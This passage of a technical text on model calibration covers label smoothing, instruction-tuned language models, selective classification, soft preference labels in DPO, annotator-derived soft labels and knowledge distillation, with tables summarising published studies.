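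Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same target probability, which may encourage the network to erase differences between its scores for those classes. A classifier trained on hard targets may give one poodle photograph a higher score for "tench" (a fish) than it gives another poodle photograph, and a student network trained on the classifier's outputs can learn from such differences. Müller and colleagues estimated how much the gap between two classes' scores reveals about which of 600 training images the network was given. Late in training with smoothing, the estimate fell to slightly more than one bit, and one bit is enough to identify which of the two classes the image belongs to.

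### Fine-tuned language models

In a language model, label smoothing takes a fraction ε of the target probability from the correct next token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has about 256,000 tokens, so when ε is 0.1, each wrong token has a target of about 0.0000004.

Huang and colleagues used reliability diagrams to show that models become more overconfident after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses). They also tested whether label smoothing prevents this. They fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, once with ordinary labels and once with smoothed labels (ε = 0.1). The table gives the ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

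| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy on MMLU never changed by more than about one percentage point. The ECE also fell in every combination on two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Memory is a practical obstacle, because computing the smoothed loss requires the score of every token in the vocabulary, and existing memory-saving code did not support label smoothing. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes. Huang and colleagues wrote one that uses 1,164 megabytes.

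The benefit depended on the model. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 models of three sizes on the same data, smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the one with 8 billion parameters but did much less for those with 3 billion and 1 billion. Their explanation starts from the model's last layer, which turns a list of $D$ internal numbers (the hidden size) into a score for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. If the internal numbers and the layer's weights are bounded, the length of the vector of scores is at most

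$$\lVert z\rVert\le\rho\sqrt D$$

where $\rho$ stands for those bounds. Smaller models have a smaller $D$ and so less room for large scores. A large vocabulary makes this limit matter more. If all other tokens have a score of zero, the top token needs a score of about 12.5 to reach a probability of one half among 256,000 tokens, but 10.4 is enough among 32,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the minimum entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities must be, grows with $|V|$ and shrinks as $\sqrt D$ grows. A small model with a large vocabulary has trouble becoming overconfident at all, and smoothing can only lower confidence, so there is little for it to correct.

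That account is plausible for the Llama models but fits Gemma2-2B badly. Gemma2-2B has a hidden size of only 2,304 and a very large vocabulary, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models in the table without smoothing, and it benefited most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a function that caps Gemma 2's scores. But capping makes scores smaller, and according to their bound, smaller scores should make overconfidence harder.

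*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in many languages, most of which rarely or never appear in the tuning data. One of its tests, GlobalMMLU, has the same questions in 42 languages. These are the average results after tuning on OpenHermes.

| Model | ECE before tuning | ECE after tuning | ECE after tuning with smoothing |
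|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

In Yoruba, which is absent from the tuning data, tuning raised the model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Smoothing the labels of the tuning data limited the harm to calibration there too. Smoothing helped less on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. For Llama 3.1 tuned on OpenHermes, it only reduced the ECE from 0.159 to 0.153. Tuning without smoothing improved Mistral-7B's calibration on that test, so instruction tuning does not always harm calibration.

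All these figures describe the softmax probabilities of the answers, not the confidence a model states in words. If a training text contains the words "I am 90% sure", smoothing makes the model a little less likely to produce the token "90", but 90 is still the most probable number.

### Smoothing only what the model already knows

Part of the overconfidence comes from fine-tuning on facts that a model has already learned. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a science dataset, by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of known questions. Calibration got worse as that share rose. Accuracy on known questions stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept climbing, whereas on unknown questions the two rose together.

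Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead kept all the questions and smoothed only the labels of the known ones. During training, their method treats a question as known if the model's loss on the correct answer is below a threshold, and it regularly updates the threshold using a separate set of questions. A slower way to identify known questions is to ask the model each one repeatedly. The two methods agreed on about 99% of multiple-choice questions and 84% of open-ended ones.

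| Dataset | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, selective smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5% | 12.3% | 4.8% |
| Winogrande (small) | 20.5% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Winogrande (medium) | 14.8% | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| BoolQ | 9.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% |

Accuracy was the same or slightly higher on all five. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. On psychology questions, the model trained on OpenBookQA still had an ECE of 14.8%, down from 23.4%.

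Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues smoothed every label, or the labels of a random selection of the same size, whereas Huang and colleagues found that smoothing did negligible harm. Their different training purposes may explain this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for a specific task, where new facts matter, while Huang and colleagues used general instruction data and tested on other material.

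Selective smoothing treats examples differently depending on whether the model already agrees with the label. A false label that matches the model's existing mistake would count as known and get the same mild correction as a true one.

### When a model can decline to answer

The main objection to smoothing concerns systems that answer only when they are confident. In selective classification, a medical classifier might answer the clear cases and send the rest to a doctor. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those. As with AUC, performance depends on whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Lowering every confidence by the same rule doesn't change that order.

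Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that smoothing makes a model's confidence worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and another to label every pixel in street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing, ε, between runs. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the models had to answer everything. When they could decline the less certain cases, the smoothed models soon did worse than those trained on hard targets, and larger values of ε did more damage. When errors on ImageNet were limited to 1%, the smoothed models could answer almost nothing. In one street scene, a smoothed model and an ordinary one both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed model was highly confident about it.

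The problem was worse on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of objects and looked at the 10% of images on which each model was most confident.

| ε | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches | Errors among all accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
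| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

This is surprising at first, because the smoothed target $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon/K$ rises with $p$, so a model that fitted its targets perfectly would keep cases in the right order. Real models fit some parts of the data better than others, and Xia and colleagues' explanation depends on this unevenness.

During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to a score $z_k$ determines how far that score moves. With ordinary cross-entropy, it is $q_k-p_k$, the model's probability minus the true one. Smoothing replaces $p_k$ with the smoothed target, which changes the gradient by

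$$\varepsilon\left(p_k-\frac1K\right)$$

Training moves scores against the gradient, so a positive value pushes the score down. For the model's top answer, $p_k$ is the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model with four classes makes two forecasts with 90% confidence, but the first has a 95% chance of being right and the second has a 40% chance. With ε at 0.1, the extra downward push on the top score is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.07 for the first forecast and 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.015 for the second. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence more in the reliable forecast than in the unreliable one.

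This argument is about training, but the networks' scores on new images are consistent with it. At the same softmax confidence, the network trained with label smoothing had a higher top score on average for wrong answers than for right ones. The network trained on hard targets had similar top scores for both.

The difference also makes a repair possible. Softmax ignores the overall level of the scores, but logit normalisation does not. It divides the top score by a measure of the size of all the scores,

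$$\frac{z_{\max}}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k|^r\bigr)^{1/r}}$$

and uses the result in place of the softmax probability to decide which cases to answer. The developer chooses the exponent $r$ using held-out examples with known answers. With $r=2$, the scores 3, 1, 1, 1 give 0.87 and the scores 5, 3, 3, 3 give 0.69, although both sets have the same top softmax probability, 0.71. Answers with an unusually high top score, which are more often wrong after smoothing, therefore move down the ranking. (The full method first subtracts the average score, which made little difference in these networks because the average was already close to zero.)

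Xia and colleagues report that normalisation recovers most of the performance lost to smoothing and has little effect on models trained with hard targets. But the resulting number can only be used to rank the answers, so a developer who also wants a probability has to fit one to observed outcomes.

It is less clear how far the objection applies to fine-tuned language models. The two studies of instruction tuning rely on accuracy and calibration error, which would not show whether smoothing had made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

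### Preference pairs

Developers also fine-tune language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats each pair as a classification problem with two answers. For a preferred response $y_1$ and a rejected response $y_2$, it computes

$$h=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

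where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. The logistic function $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$ turns $h$ into the model's implied probability that $y_1$ is the better response. The ordinary loss, $-\ln\sigma(h)$, corresponds to a hard target of 1 and keeps falling as $h$ grows.

Conservative DPO assumes that a fixed share ε of the labels are the wrong way round:

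$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(h)-\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-h)$$

The loss is now lowest at $\sigma(h)=1-\varepsilon$. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the target is 0.9. The ordinary smoothing formula would make it 0.95, because it gives half of the 0.1 back to the preferred response. The PyTorch implementation has a parameter for the flip rate named "label_smoothing" and applies one value to all pairs, so an obvious preference and a near tie get the same target.

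A soft preference label replaces this constant with a probability $\hat p$ for each pair, such as 0.7 if seven of ten annotators prefer $y_1$. The conservative loss can use it directly, with $\hat p$ in place of $1-\varepsilon$, and then trains the model until $\sigma(h)$ matches the label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that this makes a model good at predicting preferences but worse at writing responses. The paper's alternative multiplies $h$ by the strength of the preference:

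$$-\ln\sigma\bigl((2\hat p-1)\,h\bigr)$$

A label of 0.95 multiplies $h$ by 0.9, a label of 0.55 multiplies it by 0.1, and a pair with a label of 0.5 has no effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, to write plans for everyday tasks such as going to see a film. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels and judged the results. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's plan to its own or GPT-4's.

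| Training | Preferred to PaLM 2-L's plan | Preferred to GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.7% | 24.5% |
| DPO with hard labels | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| Conservative DPO with soft labels | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric averaging with soft labels | 85.5% | 72.4% |

The paper attributes the weak result for conservative DPO to a mismatch between predicting preferences and generating text. A model that closely matches the preferences in its data may still give the highest probability to a common but mediocre response, and it produces that response when it always picks the most likely words. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the plans, so the win rates partly measure agreement with that model. The researchers did not test votes from human annotators.

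Geometric averaging uses the graded label to set how much a pair counts in training, but the target is still certainty. With $\hat p=0.7$, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.4h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows, so nothing holds the model's implied probability at 0.7. A soft target is useful for calibration because the loss has its minimum at the stated probability, and geometric averaging lacks this property even though it produces the best responses.

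Newer methods estimate from the data how uncertain a preference is. *RE-PO* (2026) infers the probability that each label is correct using expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. *DPO-PRO* (2025) allows for errors in the preference probabilities themselves and shows that this amounts to penalising overconfidence where the preference is weak. Inferring which labels are wrong works best when the errors are scattered, because the other labels then contradict them. If most annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, their labels agree and tend to look reliable.

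## Annotators' votes and stated confidence as targets

Label smoothing applies the same doubt to every example. People can supply a different amount for each one, and developers have two ways to collect it. They can ask many annotators for one label each and use the share of votes as the target, or they can ask each annotator how sure they are and average the answers. With $M$ annotators, the two targets for class $k$ are

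$$t_k^{\text{votes}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[y^m=k]\qquad\qquad t_k^{\text{stated}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_k^m$$

where $y^m$ is the label from annotator $m$, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that label is $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k^m$ is the probability that annotator $m$ gives to $k$.

Suppose ten doctors read the record of one patient who may have a urinary infection.

| What the ten doctors believe | Share of votes for infection | Average stated probability |
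|---|---|---|
| Seven are certain of infection, three are certain there is none | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All ten are 70% sure of infection | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| All ten are 51% sure of infection | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Seven are 60% sure of infection, three are 60% sure there is none | 0.70 | 0.54 |

When ten doctors judge whether a patient has an infection, an average of 0.7 can mean that seven are certain there is one and three are certain there isn't, or that all ten are 70% confident. A model trained on the average gets the same target in both cases. Another test might settle the shared doubt, but it might not settle the disagreement, since the doctors who are certain may differ about which symptoms count as an infection.

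Votes don't record doubt that all the annotators share. If every doctor is 51% sure that a label is true, the vote is unanimous and the target is 1. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) use the same percentages in an example about an image to argue that developers should ask each annotator for probabilities.

### Fifty votes or six stated probabilities

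The best-known collection of votes is CIFAR-10H, the set of small pictures with labels that turned out to express too much doubt. To make it, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) paid 2,571 crowd workers $1.50 each to sort 200 pictures apiece into ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". After they removed 14 inattentive workers, they had 511,400 votes on 10,000 pictures, about 51 per picture.

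They then trained eight kinds of image network on the vote shares and, for comparison, on the ordinary hard labels. One test used 50,000 other pictures from the same collection. The hardest test used pictures of related things, such as zebras for "horse" and gazelles for "deer".

| Test pictures | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, vote shares |
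|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Related things | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The accuracy gains are small, but confidence changed more. The networks trained on votes were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. The cross-entropy in this table compares each prediction with the picture's original label, not with the votes. This is better evidence than most of what follows because the models improved at predicting something other than the votes they were trained on.

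Collecting fifty votes per picture is expensive. Collins and colleagues collected about six answers per picture, asking 248 people about 1,000 of the same pictures, mostly those with the most divided votes. Participants named the most likely class and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could add a second class with its own probability, and they ticked any classes they were sure the picture did not show. If someone gave 70 to "truck" and 20 to "automobile", the remaining 10% went to the other classes they had not ruled out.

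The researchers trained three kinds of network, changing only the labels of 900 pictures, and compared the networks' predictions for 3,000 other pictures with the CIFAR-10H vote shares.

| Labels for the 900 pictures | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 |
| Uniform labels | 1.599 | 0.203 |
| Votes (about 51 people) | 1.325 | 0.201 |
| Stated probabilities (about 6 people) | 1.369 | 0.203 |

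Labels from six people who stated probabilities were about as useful as labels from 51 people who voted, but each probability took much longer to give, so the saving in annotators' time is smaller than the difference in numbers suggests. The uniform labels, which contain no judgement about what a picture shows, reduced the calibration error as much as the human labels did. Only the cross-entropy shows that the human labels distributed uncertainty better.

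Collins and colleagues also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. This can make answers more representative, but it blurs the distinction the method was meant to preserve between a person's own confidence and disagreement among annotators. Someone who is sure that a picture shows a frog, but expects 30 of the 100 to say "bird", might reasonably report 70% confidence in "frog".

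The two kinds of target often agree roughly. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts gave probabilities for objects in photographs that already had soft labels from crowd votes. Their averages were around 0.75 to 0.85 for clear cases, 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones and 0.15 to 0.3 for incorrect ones. Those ranges are too wide to show whether a vote share of 0.9 is equivalent to an expert's stated probability of 0.9.

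### Three pharmacists and one scale

Clinical researchers were asking experts for probabilities before either of the picture datasets existed. Nguyen (2014) studied heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a potentially fatal immune reaction to a blood thinner, in *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators*, a thesis based partly on work with Hamed Valizadegan and Milos Hauskrecht. Three clinical pharmacists independently reviewed 377 snapshots of heart-surgery patients' records and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each one pointed to a risk of the reaction. They also said whether they agreed, strongly or weakly, with an alert for the patient, and the model's task was to predict this verdict.

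| Pharmacist | Alerts agreed with | Average score when agreeing | Average score when disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 51 | 14 |
| 2 | 53 | 59 | 28 |
| 3 | 106 | 48 | 39 |

The pharmacists used the scale differently. A score of 39 was ordinary when the third pharmacist rejected an alert but unusually high when the first did. Agreeing with an alert also did not mean "more likely than not", since the third pharmacist's scores averaged 48 when agreeing. This may be because a missed reaction does far more harm than a false alarm. Rounding these scores at one half would therefore not reproduce the verdicts.

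Nguyen trained models on between 20 and 250 cases and measured how well they ranked patients, using AUC. For all three pharmacists, a linear regression fitted directly to the scores did worse than ordinary classifiers trained on the verdicts. A method that learned from the verdicts and also trained the model to rank the higher-scored patient in each pair above the other, regardless of how far apart the scores were, worked better. It beat training on verdicts alone for two of the pharmacists and equalled it for the third, whose scores overlapped the most. Using the four grades of agreement in the same way helped for all three.

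The aim was to learn from fewer labelled patients. In simulations on five public datasets with 20 to 160 examples, graded labels helped most when positive cases were rare, at 10% of the data, and least when the classes were equally common. As Nguyen added noise to the graded labels, the regression fell behind classifiers that used only yes/no labels, but the ranking methods stayed ahead.

The project's web page, University of Pittsburgh's *Cost-effective labeling of data*, says a graded answer typically takes little extra effort. The picture study, where such answers were slow, involved a very different task. A pharmacist who has just read a patient's record can add a number in seconds, whereas a crowd worker can name most pictures at a glance but then has to stop and think about probabilities.

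### Confidence scores for urinary infections

UrinCheck is a Dutch hospital dataset for predicting urinary infections from age, sex and laboratory values. Diagnosis requires symptoms as well as a positive urine culture, so medical experts had to read the notes in each record. They gave each case a verdict and a confidence score from 5 to 10. An expert who gave a score of 6 or lower discussed the case with another expert until they agreed, and every final score was at least 6.

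This produced labels for 906 cultures from 810 patients. De Vries and Thierens used the 717 cultures that had a complete urinalysis and divided the scores by ten, so "infection" with a score of 8 became 0.8 for infection and 0.2 against. No soft label lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The discussions thus removed some of the doubt from the cases where the simulations on the 17 public datasets suggest graded labels are most useful.

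They applied the same training methods as in those simulations, using between 5% and 80% of the data. Soft labels did not improve the ranking of patients. The best models trained on soft labels matched the best trained on hard labels in AUC, measured against the experts' verdicts. Soft labels had no clear advantage with little data either, perhaps because the problem is easy. With only 5% of the data, about 36 cultures, most models did nearly as well as with 80%.

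Nearly all the soft-label methods produced probabilities much closer to the experts' confidence scores than the hard-label methods did. This shows better calibration to the experts, though De Vries and Thierens describe it only as better calibration. The result would be the same even if cases marked "infection, 8 out of 10" were really infections only 60% of the time.

### Corrected labels or softer ones

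Some of the gains from soft labels may come from correcting mistakes in the original labels. Collecting many votes on a picture can fix a wrong label, and corrected labels improve accuracy whether they are hard or soft. Peterson and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of using soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, using about 5,500 images of digits.

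Some of the images came from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The rest came from Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a neural network blends two digits into one image and an existing classifier's softmax probabilities provide the label. The researchers deliberately included many difficult images from both sets.

The study recruited 480 annotators, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and collected about six sets of answers per image. It did not ask for numerical probabilities because people state them poorly. It also avoided a simple tick list because people tend to tick the first plausible option and give the others less thought.

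An annotator who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes weights of 1 and 0.5, which become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If a second annotator answers "yes" only to 9, the averaged label is 1/3 for 4 and 2/3 for 9. The label therefore mixes one person's doubt with the disagreement between two people. (Giving "unsure" a full weight of 1 led to similar results.)

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on the original labels, on hard labels from the new majority vote, and on the new soft labels. Comparing the first two sets of labels shows the effect of corrections, and comparing the last two shows the effect of softness. The table gives the change in accuracy across the three networks, in percentage points, counting the new majority label as correct. Disputed images are those on which the annotators disagreed.

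| Images | From corrected labels | From softness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, disputed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Only about 3% of the MNIST labels changed, so correcting them could make little difference. In Ambiguous-MNIST, the annotators' majority differed from the original label on about a third of the images, and corrections account for most of the gain on the unanimous ones. Comparing only the original labels with the soft ones would have made that whole gain seem due to softness. Softness still added some improvement in every row. The MNIST gains are uncertain because the test set had only 457 images and the results varied between training runs. They were statistically significant only on disputed images for the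 two larger networks.

Soft labels made a bigger difference to the predicted probabilities. The next table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotators' distribution and the predictions of LeNet, the most capable of the three networks. A perfect match would have a divergence of zero.

| Training labels | MNIST, disputed | Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.214 | 1.612 |
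| New majority | 1.661 | 0.905 |
| Soft | 0.669 | 0.479 |

On unanimous images, majority labels and soft labels gave almost the same divergence. Six annotators per image were enough for these results, compared with 51 in CIFAR-10H.

As with UrinCheck, predictions are scored against the annotators' own distribution. MNIST allows a partial check, because its original labels record which digit the writer meant to write, which is close to an outcome. LeNet's Brier score against those labels on disputed images was 0.425 after training on the original labels, 0.454 with majority labels and 0.370 with soft labels. The other two networks also did best with soft labels. Training on the annotators' soft labels therefore predicted the writers' intended digits better than training on the intended digits themselves. There were only 2,131 training images, so this fits the earlier argument that credences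 can beat outcomes when there are few similar cases to average over.

The classifier's probabilities for the blended digits were a poor substitute for human uncertainty. LeNet trained on them matched the classifier's most probable digit on 88.0% of disputed test images, but matched the human majority on only 56.3%. Training on the annotators' soft labels instead raised the match with the human majority to 65.1%.

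Pavlovic and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence late in training with the share of annotators who had answered "unsure" at least once. For the network with two hidden layers on Ambiguous-MNIST, the correlation was −0.72 with soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the classifier's probabilities. The −0.72 is partly a result of the design, because the "unsure" answers went into the soft labels that the network was fitting. The classifier's labels were also soft, but their softness had almost nothing to do with which images people found hard. The comparison covers only one way of generating labels for one kind of image, and a better generator might do better.

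### What calibration means when people disagree

When annotators disagree, evaluators have to decide what counts as a correct answer, and most use the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that calibration error measured against that label is meaningless for such data.

In the language dataset ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators chose sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. A model that stated the exact vote shares for every pair would always match the majority with its first choice, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its average confidence would be only about 75%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, would therefore be 0.25. RoBERTa, a real language model fine-tuned for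 the task, had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the hypothetical model that matched the annotators exactly.

Temperature scaling then reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but it only lowered the average distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares from 0.26 to 0.22. It produced fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that were almost exactly right.

Baan and colleagues propose replacing ECE with measures that compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes on each item. The strictest is the total variation distance, which de Vries and Thierens also used. It needs many votes per item, because with a single vote for answer $y$ the distance is $1-q_y$. This is the absolute error, which rewards a model for putting all its probability on one answer.

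Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism of majority labels but keep expected calibration error (ECE). They score each prediction against a randomly drawn annotator's answer and average over 100 draws. A model that states exact vote shares then has an ECE close to zero, because an answer it gives with 70% confidence matches a random annotator's answer 70% of the time.

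The choice of label also affects the correction that developers apply after training. In a simulation, Tao and colleagues made one group of points ambiguous, with 70% of annotators choosing one class and 30% another. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against random annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The scaling had made the model more confident because the majority label for those points was always the same. On four datasets, two of which contain skin images with simulated votes from doctors, a more flexible correction fitted to the annotators' full distribution cut the ECE against random annotators by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Temperature scaling worked about as well with one randomly chosen annotation per example as with the full distribution, so developers could get much of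 the benefit by not taking a majority vote.

Tao and colleagues call the randomly drawn answer the "true label". That is reasonable for a question of interpretation, but a urinary infection is present or absent regardless of what a randomly chosen doctor would say. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this objection to Baan and colleagues, who define a model as calibrated when its probabilities match the vote shares. If annotators make independent mistakes, the share of votes for the majority answer understates the probability that this answer is right.

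Suppose each of the ten doctors is right 70% of the time, they err independently, and the probability of infection before the vote was 50%. A vote of seven to three for infection then gives odds of $(0.7/0.3)^{7-3}$, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. A model trained on the vote share would output 70%. But if all ten doctors relied on the same misleading laboratory result, their votes provide little more evidence than one opinion, and even 70% may be too high. The vote share is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the doctors erred independently.

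In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model's confidence that its answer is correct from its prediction of how people's answers will vary. They argue that one set of probabilities cannot express both. If a model gives each of three answers a probability of one third, that could mean that people are evenly divided or that the model has no basis for choosing among them. They propose using the model's ordinary probabilities for human variation and training a separate component to predict its errors.

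Training both parts well requires data that record annotators' doubt separately from their disagreement. Language datasets rarely do this, since most have only one annotation per item. ChaosNLI records annotators' votes but not their confidence. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) has each annotator give a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and, optionally, a second choice. It adjusts each annotator's confidence for miscalibration before merging the answers into one soft label. A developer who also stores the individual answers can later tell whether a 0.7 came from ten hesitant people or from seven who were sure and three who were just as sure of the opposite.

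## Another model's probabilities as targets

Collecting credences from people is slow, but a trained classifier can supply probabilities for millions of examples, including unlabelled ones, at little cost. In distillation, a developer uses the probabilities of one model, the teacher, as soft targets for training another, the student. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

### The distillation loss

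For each example, the teacher produces a raw score $z_k$ for every possible answer. The developer divides the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$r_k^{(T)}=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature brings them closer together. Suppose the teacher assigns a day at the weather station probabilities of 0.98 for rain, 0.015 for snow, 0.004 for cloud and 0.001 for sun. The last three are so small that they barely affect training. At $T=4$ the four probabilities become 0.56, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10, so the student can learn that the day looked more like snow than like sun.

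The developer softens the student's probabilities $q$ at the same temperature and minimises

$$L=(1-\lambda)\Bigl(-\sum_k t_k\ln q_k\Bigr)+\lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(r^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\bigr)$$

The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy against the true label $t$, and the right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. The weight $\lambda$ sets the teacher's influence, and at $\lambda=1$ the student is trained without true labels. Softening shrinks the gradients, and the factor $T^2$ compensates. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

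### An overconfident 0.98

Suppose a teacher gives rain a probability of 0.98 on mornings when the true probability is 0.7. Its score for rain is then 3.89 higher than its score for no rain, since $\ln(0.98/0.02)=3.89$. A temperature of 2 halves this difference and lowers the target to 0.875. But the student's scores are also halved during training, so the student matches the target when its own difference is 3.89. At $T=1$, the student then gives rain a probability of 0.98, the same as the teacher.

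| Training method | Average target for rain | Student's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only, $T=1$ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Teacher only, both softened at $T=2$ | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| Teacher only, teacher alone softened at $T=2$ | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Teacher only, teacher alone softened at $T=4.6$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half teacher, half outcomes, $T=1$ | 0.84 | 0.84 |

These forecasts follow from the earlier result that a model that pools similar cases learns their average target. Softening only the teacher's probabilities can remove the error, but the developer needs outcomes to find the right temperature. Mixing outcomes into the targets helps only if the student doesn't memorise them.

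### Teacher calibration and student accuracy

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained two small image networks on CIFAR-100, each with 17 teachers in turn. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% of the variation in one student's accuracy and 90% in the other's. The teacher's accuracy explained only 68% and 56%.

The 17 teachers differed in other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that calibration was the cause. But the researchers also softened the teachers' probabilities, which leaves a teacher's accuracy unchanged. In six pairings of teachers and students with similar designs, this raised the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

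Kim and colleagues explain the gain by treating an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the hard label. On a rainy morning, the teacher's 0.98 is a mixture of 7% of the calibrated 0.7 and 93% of the hard label 1, so it adds almost nothing to the label. The approximation works only when the teacher's most probable answer is right. That is usually the case on training data, but not on the three mornings in ten that are dry.

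A different team, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), argue in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* that a single temperature cannot restore distinctions the teacher has lost. They fine-tune the teacher with a loss that rewards spread-out probabilities on examples that are hard for it. Then, wherever the teacher's top answer is wrong, they move up to half of that answer's probability to the true answer. On a dry morning, moving half would cut the 0.98 for rain to 0.49. The average target over ten mornings would fall from 0.98 to 0.83, and the correction would come entirely from the true labels.

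In their tests on five text-classification datasets, a small four-layer student reached an average accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 88.2% with ordinary distillation. They also report better calibration on data that differ from the training set. The 2025 study, by contrast, measured the benefit in accuracy, but an accurate student can still be overconfident.

### Students that are better calibrated than their teachers

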